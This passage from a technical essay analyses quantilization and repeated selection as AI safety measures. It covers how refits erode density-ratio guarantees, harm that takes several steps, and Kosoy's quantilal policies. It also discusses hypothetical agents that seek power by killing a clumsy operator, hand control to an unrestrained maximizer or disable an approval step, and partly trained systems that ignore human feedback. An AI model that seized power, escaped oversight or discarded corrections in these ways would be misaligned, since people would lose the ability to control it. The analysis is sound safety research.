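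The guarantee ends as soon as the designer fits a model to the survivors and draws fresh options from it.

### A bell curve on a rising line

Fresh samples don't guarantee that the process reaches the best option. *Matching Inductive Search Bias and Problem Structure in Continuous Estimation–of–Distribution Algorithms* (Bosman and Grahl, 2006) shows that it can stall even with unlimited samples if the model has the wrong shape.

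They place the options along a line, with a score that rises steadily to the right. The base distribution is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each round keeps the top fraction *q* and fits a new normal distribution with the survivors' mean and variance. Because only the ranking matters, the outcome is the same for any score that rises to the right, whether gently or steeply. Let *z* be the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *q* of the probability above it, and *φ*(*z*) the curve's height there. One round changes the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* as follows:

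$$\mu_{k+1} = \mu_k + d\,\sigma_k, \qquad \sigma_{k+1} = \sqrt{c}\;\sigma_k, \qquad d = \frac{\varphi(z)}{q}, \qquad c = 1 + z\,d - d^2.$$

At *q* = 0.1, *d* is 1.755 and √*c* is 0.411. The first refit moves the mean 1.755 standard deviations to the right but shrinks the deviation to 0.411 of its former size, so the next refit moves the mean only 0.411 times as far. The steps form a geometric series with the sum

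$$\frac{d}{1-\sqrt{c}} \approx 2.98$$

original standard deviations. (Two of the paper's printed formulas exchange *c* and *d*.) The mean never gets further than that, although the score goes on rising. About 0.14% of the base distribution lies beyond this point, so one in every 700 ordinary draws would beat the option on which the process settles.

The density ratio keeps growing all the same, because the distribution becomes ever narrower around that point.

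| Rounds at *q* = 0.1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Largest density ratio | Largest density ratio with exact refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.17 | 139 | 100 |
| 3 | 2.77 | 0.070 | 690 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 2.97 | 0.0048 | 17,000 | 1 million |
| 11 | 2.98 | 0.00006 | 1.5 million | 100 billion |

In the first two rounds the ratio exceeds the limit for exact refits, because the bell curve doesn't match the shape of the selected slice. Later it grows more slowly, by a factor of about 2.4 per round instead of 10. A guarantee that starts from a one-in-a-million risk lasts ten rounds instead of five, but the optimum remains just as unreachable.

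The process stalls because the bell curve fitted to the survivors describes typical ones well but makes exceptional ones far too rare. Under the base distribution, about three options in 100,000 lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. After one exact round of selection, ten times as many lie above that point. After one round with a refit to a bell curve, only about two in 100 million do, over 1,000 times fewer than before selection began.

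The effect on safety depends on where the harmful options are. Suppose they are the top millionth of the ranking, as in the worst case for repeated selection with exact refits. Six exact rounds would make catastrophe certain. With the bell curve, the first refit lowers the risk from one in a million to less than one in a trillion, and later rounds lower it further. But suppose the same one-in-a-million share of harmful options sits in a thin band around 2.98. After a dozen or so rounds, the agent takes one of them almost every time. A designer who could rule out harm in that region would have a good argument for safety, but quantilization was supposed to work without knowing which options are harmful.

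Milder steps here both delay the final mean and lower it. The mean stops after rising 3.87 standard deviations at *q* = 0.01, 2.01 at *q* = 0.5, and 1.25 at *q* = 0.9, a level that 11% of the base distribution exceeds. With exact refits, the mean would end up in the same place for all four fractions.

### Models too crude to settle on one option

Some models can't put all their probability on the best option, however often the process repeats. *Cross-Entropy method* (Dambreville, 2018) gives the example of an agent that either continues or ends at each step and earns one point per action. The model has one parameter, the probability *λ* of continuing, and the sampler discards any run of more than *T* actions.

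With *T* = 2, the valid runs are "end", worth one point, and "continue, end", worth two. As *λ* approaches 1, the two runs become equally likely and the average score approaches 1.5, the upper limit for this family of models. But the refit sets *λ* to one minus the reciprocal of the elite's average length, so even an elite consisting only of two-action runs gives *λ* = 0.5. The longer run then appears one time in three, the average score is 1.33, and every later round produces the same result.

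Dambreville traces the shortfall to the discarded runs, which the refit doesn't account for. The standard cross-entropy method fits the distribution that remains after the discards, and reaches the best *λ*. Dambreville reports that the standard method generally works rather well even when its models can't represent the optimum, but leaves open what guarantees this.

In both versions the agent stays random and the density ratio stays small. If *λ* starts at 0.25, the longer run has a probability of 0.2, and its density ratio ends at 1.7 with the faulty refit and 2.5 with the correct one. So with a sufficiently crude model, a useful guarantee survives endless repetition, as it does with a fixed batch. But such a model can't become very good at anything that requires a precise choice.

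### Repairs that make the search stronger

Engineers who use these methods for optimization regard early settling as a defect. In one of Bosman and Grahl's demonstrations, the best option was at 0 and the first samples lay between −10 and −5. The basic method stalled on the slope before reaching the best option. They propose adaptive variance scaling, which multiplies the fitted variance by a factor before drawing new samples. The factor grows by about 11% after each round that improves the best score and shrinks by 10% after each round that doesn't. At *q* = 0.1, the spread stops shrinking once the factor passes 5.9, which takes 17 improving rounds in a row. With this change, the method found the optimum.

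In *SDR*, Bosman, Grahl and Rothlauf tested the idea on harder problems. In two of them, the score improves without end as one variable grows. The samples started between −5 and 5, and a run counted as a success only if it reached a score that required this variable to pass ten billion. The versions with variance scaling solved these problems in at least 95 of 100 runs. The team also dropped the upper limit on the scaling factor, reasoning that the variance would grow by itself to the largest size that still brought improvement. They enlarged the variance only when the improvements lay far from the mean.

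In the bell-curve calculation, such a repair keeps the mean moving indefinitely. If the designer resets the standard deviation to its original value after each refit, every round at *q* = 0.1 moves the mean another 1.755 standard deviations. After ten rounds it has moved about 17.5 standard deviations, to a region where the base distribution has a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁸. The guarantee is lost after the first round, because the density ratio of two bell curves with equal widths and different means has no cap and increases without limit towards the right.

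A slower update may not be safer, because it can widen the bell curve. Suppose the designer fits each new curve to an equal mix of elite samples and samples from the whole previous batch. In the first round, the mean moves half as far, 0.88 standard deviations instead of 1.755. But the two groups have different averages, so the mixture is wider than either group, and its standard deviation grows by 16% per round.

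| Refit at *q* = 0.1 | Mean after ten rounds | Standard deviation after ten rounds | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite only | 2.98 | 0.00014 | about 610,000 |
| Elite only, deviation reset to 1 | 17.5 | 1 | no limit |
| Half elite, half previous batch | 19.1 | 4.6 | no limit |

The mean moves furthest when the designer pools unselected samples with the selected ones, even though this looks like moderation. If the designer instead averages the old and new standard deviations, the mean still stops at 2.98. Costa, Jones and Kroese's theorem gives a similar result to the pooled calculation for bit strings, where a smaller step makes the process more likely to find the best string.

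Other repairs follow the same pattern. Bosman and Grahl mention an earlier experiment in which keeping the variance at 1 or more let a search solve problems it otherwise couldn't. A later paper by Bosman and colleagues identifies a fault that variance scaling doesn't fix. With two or more variables, the fitted curve can stretch across the slope instead of along it. Their correction also shifts the mean in the direction it has been moving. Krejca analyses an algorithm that counters drift by changing a bit's probability only on statistically significant evidence, and proves that it solves two standard test problems quickly.

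So early settling is an unreliable basis for safety, because people who want better scores will see a stalled process as broken, and the standard fixes restore the behaviour that the stall prevented.

### A variant that provably reaches the best option

Joseph and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees*, note that the standard cross-entropy method finds only local optima, which are better than neighbouring options but not necessarily the best overall. The method can also make no progress at all. In their example, the score is zero everywhere except on one spike, and fewer than a tenth of the starting samples land on it. With an elite fraction of 0.1, the score threshold is then zero, so every sample meets it and each refit reproduces the starting distribution.

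Their version makes three changes. It draws most samples from the current model but a fixed share *λ* from the original distribution. It weights each elite sample by an exponential of its score, so that exceptional samples count much more than adequate ones. It updates the model in small steps, and only when the elite threshold has risen. They prove that under certain conditions the model converges with probability 1 to a single point, the best option overall.

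The proof's central claim is that the model can settle only where the elite threshold equals the highest achievable score. If it settled on an inferior option, at least the elite fraction of the samples would have to reach that score. But none of the settled model's samples would reach it, and the original distribution is continuous, so it has zero probability of producing the best option exactly. The model therefore can't settle on an inferior option.

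The theorem's conditions are demanding. The score must be smooth and have a unique best option, and both the starting variance and the strength of the exponential weighting must exceed thresholds whose values aren't given. The theorem also assumes that some measure of distance from the optimum shrinks along the model's average path, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. On the spike example, the algorithm succeeded with one set of values, diverged when Joseph and Bhatnagar halved the strength of the weighting, and settled on an inferior option when they lowered the starting variance from 1.0 to 0.8.

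The fixed share of original samples closely resembles anchoring, a possible safeguard that mixes a fixed share of the original base distribution into every refit, but in this algorithm its purpose is to aid optimization rather than limit it. The original distribution keeps supplying candidates from regions the model no longer samples, and selection discards the ordinary ones and keeps any that score higher. Because selection continues, the original samples do little to restrain the process, and with *λ* = 0.1, nine samples in ten eventually come from a model concentrated on the single best option.

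### Noisy scores and the pull towards gambles

All of these results assume that an option gets the same score every time. When scores depend partly on luck, elite selection favours gambles, as it did in the choice between a steady score of 5 and an occasional 10.

Dambreville gives an example in which the gamble can also lose. One option always yields 1, and the other yields 2 or −2 with equal probability. The process settles on the gamble, however large the possible loss. If the bad outcome were −2,000, the elite would be the same, but the gamble's average would be −999.

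Luck can also prevent selection from improving part of an agent's behaviour. In another of Dambreville's examples, circumstances are good or bad with equal probability. Good circumstances add two points and the right action adds one. Roughly half the samples in a batch come from good circumstances, and these outscore all the rest, so the elite contains no samples from bad circumstances. The agent learns the right action for good circumstances but still chooses at random in bad ones, so it averages 1.75 points instead of the best possible 2.

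Goschin, Littman and Ackley prove which option selection favours in the long run, given a very large population and a fixed set of options with random scores. If each round keeps the top fraction *q*, the winner is the option with the highest (1 − *q*) quantile, the score it exceeds with probability *q*. This is the median when *q* = 0.5 and the 90th percentile when *q* = 0.1. If options instead reproduce in proportion to their scores, the one with the highest average wins. Under tournament selection, the population can cycle without ever settling.

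They illustrate this with a dice game. A player rolls repeatedly and adds up the points, but a four ends the game and wipes out the score. Three competing strategies stop at 10, 16 and 22 points. In simulations with 100 players, keeping the top half consistently led to the strategy that stops at 10, and keeping the top tenth led to the one that stops at 22. Proportional selection heavily favoured the one that stops at 16.

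A player who aims for 10 gets there about 54% of the time, one who aims for 16 about 40%, and one who aims for 22 about 29%. Only the first strategy has a median score above zero, because the other two fail more than half the time. But a player who stops at 10 can never score more than 15, so the top tenth of scores come from players who aimed for 22 and reached it. Stronger selection thus produced a more reckless player, who ends with nothing 71% of the time.

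A small *q* can hurt in a second way if the quantilizer ranks single outcomes instead of expected utility. Repeated rounds push such a quantilizer towards gambles, and if the harm comes mainly from bad luck, the harmful options are among those that become more likely to be chosen.

The size of this shortfall varies on ordinary problems. Dambreville ran 1,000 random problems, each with 100 options and 100 possible circumstances. The basic method reached 93.9% of the best possible average score. Averaging each option's score over 100 sampled circumstances raised this to 99%, and weighting all samples by their scores, without a cut-off, gave 99.1%. When the noise affects all options equally, the same option has the highest average and the highest percentile, and the main difficulty is telling options apart. Krejca proves that two algorithms that update gradually can find the best bit string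 under this kind of noise, in a time that grows only polynomially with the noise's variance.

Goschin and colleagues offer a corrected cross-entropy method for noisy scores. It weights samples in proportion to their scores when refitting, so it optimizes the average score, and in their tests it could improve the quality of the solutions. Joseph and Bhatnagar, in *Revisiting the Cross Entropy Method with Applications in Stochastic Global Optimization*, also handle noisy scores and prove that their algorithm finds the global optimum. These corrections remove the bias towards gambles, which is one of the obstacles that keep repeated selection from reaching the highest expected proxy utility.

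## The view that many mild decisions in a row can stay mild

Repeated selection becomes dangerous when each round starts from a distribution that earlier rounds have changed. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing every decision against the same original base distribution and never learning from its own choices. Taylor showed that the expected harm from such an agent is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however many decisions it makes, provided that the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision and that no decision affects later situations. The case for long sequences of mild decisions depends on how closely real tasks meet these conditions, and on whether a better design can work without them.

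### Independent decisions whose costs add up

Suppose a trading program places 1,000 orders a day, and the orders of the human traders it imitates cause an average of £2 of hidden harm each. If the program quantilizes every order with *q* = 0.1, the one-step guarantee limits the average harm per order to £20. Averages add, so the limit for the day is £20,000, ten times the traders' total of £2,000. In general, if decision *i* has a cost *c*ᵢ that is never negative, then for *n* decisions

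$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q[c_i] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_p[c_i].$$

More decisions raise both totals, so the factor between them stays at 1/*q*.

The density ratio for a whole sequence is still the product of the ratios for its orders, but if each order causes harm separately from the others, only the ratios for single orders matter, and these never exceed 10.

A factor of ten can still be large. Suppose each decision a person makes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe.

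| Number of decisions | Chance of catastrophe under the base distribution | Highest chance for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

In the worst case, a quantilizer carries almost the same risk as people who make ten times as many decisions. A person who makes 50 decisions a day needs more than five years to make 100,000, while a program might make that many in an afternoon. So a risk that nobody would notice over a human career can become likely soon after the program is deployed, even though the theorem still holds.

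### Harm that takes several steps

The additive limit fails if harm requires a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster happens only if an operator disables an alarm and later opens a valve, and each act has a base probability of 0.01. If the acts are independent, a human operator does both one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise each probability to 0.1, so it can do both one time in 100. The risk grows a hundredfold, although each act becomes only ten times as likely.

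The factor depends on how many decisions a single harm requires, which may be far fewer than the agent makes. If every harm comes from a pair of independent decisions, and the total cost is the sum over all pairs, the expected cost is at most 1/*q*² times the base cost, however many decisions the agent makes. For groups of up to *m* decisions, the factor is 1/*q*ᵐ. Designers who know that disasters in some field take at most two mistakes therefore still have a useful guarantee. Without such a limit, *m* may be as large as the number of decisions.

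Taylor gives a deliberately extreme example. Every minute, an agent buys or sells one share of Google stock, each with a 50% chance under the base distribution. Unknown to the designers, another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and, after a million of them, runs the file as a program. A certain sequence of trades would encode a dangerous AI. An agent that always traded in this sequence would make each trade only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so on the additive assumption it would do at most twice as much harm. Yet the base distribution produces that sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000.

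Taylor acknowledges that an agent that quantilized each trade for profit would have no tendency to produce the dangerous file. But the example shows that a small density ratio at every step isn't enough to rule out harm from the whole sequence. To conclude that the agent is safe, a designer also needs to know something about the ranking, in this case that it is unrelated to the file. The original guarantee was attractive partly because it held for any ranking.

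### Steps that lead to unfamiliar situations

Taylor's theorem treats decisions as separate games, but in most jobs one action helps determine the next situation. Suppose a boiler operator raises the pressure one notch each hour with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it to normal. Six rises in a row take the boiler to a pressure at which nobody has run it. The chance that an operator does this in any given six hours is one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 whose proxy utility increases with pressure raises it every hour, so it is certain to reach that pressure in six hours.

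The 1/*q* limit still holds at the new pressure, but it now limits the risk to ten times the risk from operators acting at that pressure, which nobody has measured. Their safety record comes from ordinary pressures. At the new pressure they might panic or misread the dial, and predictions from a model trained on their past behaviour would only be guesses. An action that was safe in a million ordinary hours may also be disastrous in these conditions.

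*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Over a long task, a small change in how the agent chooses actions in one state can make undesirable states much more likely. The study compared two penalties for keeping agents close to a base policy, a trusted rule for choosing actions. The first penalized differences in action probabilities, and the second penalized differences in which states agents visited and which actions they took there. Across five environments, the second consistently prevented harmful exploitation of the proxy reward better than the first. In one of these environments, where agents managed glucose levels, the second penalty directly discouraged unusual levels.

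### Kosoy's quantilal policies

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) completes an extension of quantilization that also limits visits to states. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a known proxy reward. The extension replaces the base distribution over single actions with a reference policy σ, which might describe how a person does the whole job.

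Every policy π has a state-visit distribution *Z*_π, where *Z*_π(*s*) is the probability that the agent is in state *s* when an observer stops the process at a random time. The observer stops at step *n* with probability (1 − λ)λⁿ, where the discount factor λ determines how much the future counts. If λ = 0.99, the average stopping time is 99 steps, and states that the agent visits only after a thousand steps hardly count.

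The agent then plays against an imaginary adversary, who assigns each state a hidden penalty *P*(*s*) that is never negative. The only other restriction is that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most 1. The agent chooses its policy without knowing the penalties, to maximize the guaranteed value of its average reward minus η times its average penalty, where η sets how much the penalties matter. A natural choice for η is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward under the reference policy, counting only overstatements. The guaranteed value is then a lower limit on the average true reward, provided the proxy's error, like the penalty, depends only on the state.

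As in Taylor's optimality proof for single choices, the adversary does best by putting the whole penalty where the probability has grown most, which here means on one state. If the reference policy visits that state 1% of the time and the agent 10%, the penalty can be 100 and the agent pays 10 on average, the ratio of the two visit probabilities. The agent's problem therefore becomes

$$\max_\pi \left[\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s) \;-\; \eta\, e^{D_\infty(Z_\pi \,\|\, Z_\sigma)}\right], \qquad e^{D_\infty(Z_\pi \,\|\, Z_\sigma)} = \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

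*D*∞ is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, the logarithm of the largest ratio. Its exponential is that ratio, so the agent maximizes its reward minus η times the largest factor by which any state's share of visits grows. Kosoy calls a policy that solves this problem quantilal.

Suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time in an office, 9% in a warehouse and 1% in a control room, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 respectively, and η = 0.1. An agent that stayed in the control room would earn 3, but its largest ratio would be 100, so its guaranteed value would be 3 − 10 = −7. If the agent could divide its time freely, it would do best by spending 90% in the warehouse and 10% in the control room. Its reward would be 1.2 and its largest ratio 10, so its guaranteed value would be 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. An ordinary quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose the same split, because the warehouse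 and control room together make up the best-scoring tenth of the reference visits.

The layout of the building may rule this out. If every trip starts and ends in the office, and each step takes the agent from one room to another or leaves it in the office, then in the long run it must spend at least half its time in the office. Its best policy is then to leave the office every time, going to the warehouse on 90% of trips and the control room on the other 10%. The largest ratio falls to 5, the reward to 0.6 and the guaranteed value to 0.1. The agent still chooses rooms at random, whereas an ordinary optimal policy never has to be random.

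In the general case, at least one quantilal policy is Markov, meaning its choices depend only on the current state and the time. If the discount is geometric, as above, at least one is also stationary, so its choices depend only on the state. An agent can follow it without remembering how much selection it has already applied, because the calculation that produced the policy already accounts for all future visits.

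Computing such a policy is not much harder than ordinary optimization. Kosoy writes the problem as a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient algorithms. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must sum to 1, be consistent with the starting state and the transition probabilities, and be zero for any state the reference policy never visits. For every other state, the guaranteed value can be at most the average reward minus η times that state's visit ratio. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy. If all the inputs are fractions, the algorithm finds an exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the input.

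This goes well beyond Taylor's independent games, because actions can now have lasting effects. The boiler agent would be penalized for spending time at an unfamiliar pressure even if each notch looked harmless. But the designer has to know the transition probabilities and how often the reference policy visits each state. A state that people visit one time in ten million would be hard to tell apart from one they never visit, and the difference matters because the agent is not allowed to enter states that people never visit.

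### What penalties on states leave out

Kosoy's penalties are still summed over time, so the adversary can punish the agent for being in a state, but not for a combination of visits unless the state records those visits. In the stock-trading example, a state that describes only the current price leaves out the dangerous file. A designer who knows about the file can add it to the state, but a million trades then give 2^1,000,000 possible files. With that many states, even an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states is too slow to be useful.

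If the state contains the complete history, the limit applies to the joint density ratio of the whole action sequence, which is the same quantity that grows so fast under step-by-step quantilization. Limiting it protects against every combination of actions but makes selection much weaker. In practice, the designer has to decide which parts of the past could matter for harm, and the guarantee covers only those.

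A limit on visits can also block good changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a penalty on unusual visits could separate real improvements from exploitation of a faulty reward. In each of four small grid environments, the study compared a safe starting policy, a policy trained on the faulty reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. It then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest.

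Often no suitable weight existed. With a distance based on the chi-squared divergence, ten training runs in the Rocks and Diamonds environment produced no suitable weight for either of the two types of policy tested. In Tomato Watering, a suitable weight existed in none of the ten runs for the first type and three for the second. In Absent Supervisor, one existed in all ten runs for the first type and four for the second.

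Suppose the safe policy scores 10 on the faulty reward, the good policy 12 and the exploitative policy 20, and that the good policy is at distance 1 from the safe one and the exploitative policy at distance 2. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight on distance is below 2, and it beats the exploitative one only if the weight is above 8, so no weight makes the good policy the best of the three.

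These distances average over states, while Kosoy's objective depends only on the largest ratio, so the experiment is not a direct test of quantilal policies. *Correlated Proxies* gives some reason to expect the largest ratio to work better. In that paper, chi-squared divergence often beat KL divergence because it penalizes visits to rare states more heavily, and the largest ratio is even more sensitive to such visits. But any measure of distance from people's usual behaviour will also penalize a good plan that takes the agent somewhere new.

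### Selecting a whole plan at once

An agent can avoid multiplying ratios by quantilizing once, over complete plans or policies ranked by total proxy utility. The 1/*q* limit then applies to every possible harm, including those that depend on a combination of actions. For the alarm and the valve, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would raise the risk from one in 10,000 to at most one in 1,000, instead of one in 100.

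Taylor compares the two methods in a game where a player chooses two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base distribution picks both numbers at random, and *q* is 0.125. A quantilizer that treats each number separately always chooses numbers above 0.875. One that treats them jointly chooses at random among all pairs that sum to at least 1.5. Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. Separate selection makes such pairs 64 times as likely as under the base distribution, and joint selection makes them 8 times as likely. Separate selection also scores higher, averaging 1.875 against 1.67.

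The difference in performance grows with the number of decisions. A common objection to step-by-step quantilization is that 100 actions at the 99th percentile do not make a 99th-percentile plan. Suppose each action's score follows a standard bell curve and the scores add up. The actions in a 99th-percentile plan then need to average only about the 59th percentile, because high and low scores largely cancel out over 100 actions. If every action is at the 99th percentile, a plan drawn from the base distribution would score at least as high less than one time in 10¹¹⁹.

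The same bell curves show what whole-plan selection gives up. At *q* = 0.1, with gains in standard deviations of a single action's score:

| How the agent selects 100 actions | Average gain in total score | Largest density ratio for a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each action separately | 175 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| Ten blocks of ten actions | 55 | 10¹⁰ |
| One complete plan | 18 | 10 |

To gain 175 by selecting complete plans, the agent would need a *q* of about 10⁻⁶⁸, and a *q* that small would make the guarantee worthless. If harms come from single actions, step-by-step selection achieves the same gain while multiplying the expected harm by at most 10. Supporters of step-by-step selection can fairly point out that a designer who insists on the joint limit gives up most of the benefit to prevent combinations of actions that may do no harm.

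Whole-plan selection also takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to generate and evaluate many complete plans to find a good one. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing a model's outputs provides few bits of selection for the computation it uses, and that a larger or longer-trained model would probably use that computation better. A thousand samples provide about 10 bits. Spread over 100 actions, this is 0.1 bits per action, compared with 3.3 bits per action when the agent quantilizes each one at *q* = 0.1.

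*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) finds a further difficulty when the observed reward is false in some states. Suppose an agent can stay in any state and picks one at random from those that show a reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. If these are 10% of all states and 1% of all states are corrupt, at most a tenth of the candidates are corrupt, so the average true reward is at least 0.81. If the agent can't stay in one state, it must choose among whole policies, and the paper proves the same guarantee only under an additional assumption. Without that assumption, the guarantee may be much weaker, though it still rules out the total loss that an ordinary reward maximizer can suffer.

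A demanding goal can make selecting whole plans more dangerous than selecting one step at a time. Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) describes a hypothetical agent that has to place a brick on a tower at every step. Under the base distribution, it places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, places a brick and kills the human operator with probability 10⁻²⁰, and otherwise does nothing. The operator is clumsy and will knock over any tower that contains a wobbly brick, so wobbly bricks are acceptable only after the operator is dead. The agent picks randomly among all plans that complete the tower, in proportion to their base probability.

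Killing the operator early doubles the number of acceptable bricks at every later step, so the share of successful plans that include the killing grows exponentially with the number of bricks. The share is about one in 22,000 for a tower of 50 bricks, passes one half at 65, and exceeds 99% at 75. If wobbly bricks never cause trouble, killing the operator doesn't open up any new plans, and the risk remains small until the tower has around 10²⁰ bricks. Kwa takes this as a simplified model of power-seeking, in which an agent gains power early because power makes many later plans workable.

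This result is due to the size of the goal. Only about one base plan in 10⁴² completes a 75-brick tower, so the agent is a whole-plan quantilizer with *q* near 10⁻⁴². At *q* = 0.1, the limit on the risk of murder would be less than one in 10¹⁷, but the agent would almost never finish the tower.

A step-by-step quantilizer does much better in this game. If it ranks each action by the chance of finishing the tower, placing a normal brick and killing the operator rank highest. With *q* = 0.1, it kills the operator with probability 10⁻¹⁹ at each step and otherwise places a normal brick. It completes every tower, and its total risk of killing the operator over 75 steps is less than one in 10¹⁷. Its successful plan is harmless and about 10⁴⁵ times likelier than under the base distribution. This is a favourable case, because the harm is a single very rare act and the agent can tell at every step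 which actions keep the tower on course. But it shows that a huge joint density ratio can be compatible with a tiny risk.

### Handing control to a maximizer

A single act can undo the mildness of all later decisions. A quantilizer might start a program that maximizes the proxy utility without restraint, or rewrite itself to do so. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficers have a strong reason to become maximizers. If a satisficer could reach its threshold with some strategy, a maximizer would achieve at least as high an expected utility. When the strategy is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach the threshold.

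A commenter on Armstrong's post described a game show in which a satisficer can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximizer. The satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether it gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a round where it can accept 9 or decline and receive 10. As a satisficer it will accept the 9, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it becomes a maximizer before the toss, it will decline the 9 and receive 10, so it can expect 9.

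Another commenter objected that the problem disappears if the utility stops rising at the threshold, because the agent then gains nothing from more paperclips. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility. The discussion also showed that the definition of a satisficer includes no rule for choosing among several acceptable options, so it doesn't exclude the dangerous ones. A quantilizer has such a rule, which is why MIRI expects it to avoid delegating if people very rarely delegate.

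This is a good answer for one decision. But Armstrong's argument also implies that delegation may rank near the top whenever it's available and the proxy utility includes later results. The quantilizer will then delegate 1/*q* times as often as people do, so we should expect the worst case. If the base probability of delegating is one in a million per decision and *q* = 0.1, the chance that the quantilizer delegates at least once in 100,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with 9.5% for the people in the base distribution. Once it delegates, no limit applies to what the successor does.

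Taylor's additive theorem assumes a series of independent games, in which no action can affect who plays the next one, so it doesn't cover delegation. The theorem can be extended to delegation if all future loss is counted as loss from the act of delegating. The expected loss is then at most ten times that of the base distribution. This bound helps little if the loss is permanent and the base distribution is itself likely to cause it eventually.

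A gradual handover can be even more likely. Suppose it takes three independent acts, such as installing a program, giving it access to a company's accounts and turning off the approval step, each with a base probability of 0.01. The base probability of all three is one in a million, but step-by-step quantilization at *q* = 0.1 can raise it to one in 1,000. At that rate, the risk of a handover is about 63% after 1,000 opportunities. If the handover were a single act with the same one-in-a-million base probability, it would take 100,000 opportunities to reach that risk.

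Kosoy's method can include a state in which a maximizer is in control, and it counts all the time spent there. But its protection weakens as the horizon lengthens. Suppose the state is permanent and the reference policy enters it with probability one in a million per step. The reference policy then spends about 9% of its discounted time there when the average horizon is 100,000 steps, and 99% when it is 100 million. At the longer horizon, an agent that handed over control immediately would spend only 1.01 times as much discounted time in the state as the reference policy, so the penalty would be very small.

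Selecting a complete plan does not solve the problem either. For a job of 100,000 decisions, 9.5% of the base plans include a handover. If these plans score highest, a whole-plan quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks one of them about 95% of the time, more often than the step-by-step agent. To keep the worst case below 1% with either method, the base probability of a handover could be at most about one in 100 million per decision. Confirming that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take a record of some 300 million human decisions without a handover.

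## Whether new feedback in each round can hold the risk down

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator is no better at detecting harm in later rounds than in the first. In practice, developers observe the current system, collect new human judgements, and train a better evaluator before selecting again. If each evaluator detects dangerous options that the previous one missed, the risk could fall from round to round, even though every selection can multiply it. People who accept the mathematics of repeated selection still disagree about whether evaluators can improve fast enough.

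### How feedback enters a recursive quantilizer

Demski's recursive quantilizer relies on this kind of improvement. The systems selected at each stage supply the value function and safe distribution for the next. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the first value function may do little more than turn people's explicit ratings into a score. Later ones can also use written comments and the context of a rating to discount ratings given by mistake. The training data would include examples of people inspecting a system's code or reasoning and marking it as acceptable or bad, so that later systems learn to inspect each other. No system judges itself, because its judge comes from a separate series of selections.

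People keep some control through the first stage, which takes their feedback literally. If they see a system do something stupid, they can add feedback that rules out every system that does the same thing at that stage. They can also rule out systems that fail to mark others down for it.

This works cleanly only if all the feedback is available at the start. In a real project, people would add feedback after seeing intermediate systems, and those systems would already be interpreting it. Demski warns that a partly developed system could start ignoring feedback on important matters where it is sure that people are mistaken. Demski expects repeated selection to produce nonsense with very little human input. With a moderate amount, it may produce capable systems with bad values, and it reliably produces good ones only with enough input. It is hard to tell in advance which of these cases applies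 to a project.

Demski's possible way to avoid growing risk depends on this improvement. It would let later stages select against dangers that earlier stages could guard against only by selecting weakly. Demski says it isn't clear how to show that the improvement is large enough to keep the total risk small, but a short calculation shows how large it must be.

### How good each check has to be

Suppose that a fraction *c* of the base distribution is catastrophic and that the evaluator misses a share *d* of it. The evaluator puts the catastrophic options it recognizes at the bottom of the ranking, so the quantilizer doesn't pick them. The missed options have a total probability of *dc*. In the worst case, they all lie in the top *q*, and selection makes them 1/*q* times as likely. If the output becomes the next base distribution, then

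$$c_{k+1} \;\le\; \frac{d}{q}\,c_k.$$

This bound falls only if *d* is less than *q*, so the evaluator must catch more than 90% of the catastrophic options in every round at *q* = 0.1, and more than 99% at *q* = 0.01.

The risks of separate rounds also add up. If a bad system gets through one round, it can propose a safe distribution that contains only bad systems, so even a good evaluator can only choose a bad one. When *d* is less than *q*, the risks of all rounds sum to at most *cd*/(*q* − *d*). The table assumes *q* = 0.1 and a starting risk of one in a million.

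| Share of catastrophic options missed (*d*) | Largest change in risk per round | Bound after six rounds, per million | Sum over all rounds, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | 1,000,000 | no limit |
| 0.2 | × 2 | 64 | no limit |
| 0.1 | × 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.09 | × 0.9 | 0.53 | 9 |
| 0.05 | × 0.5 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.01 | × 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.11 |

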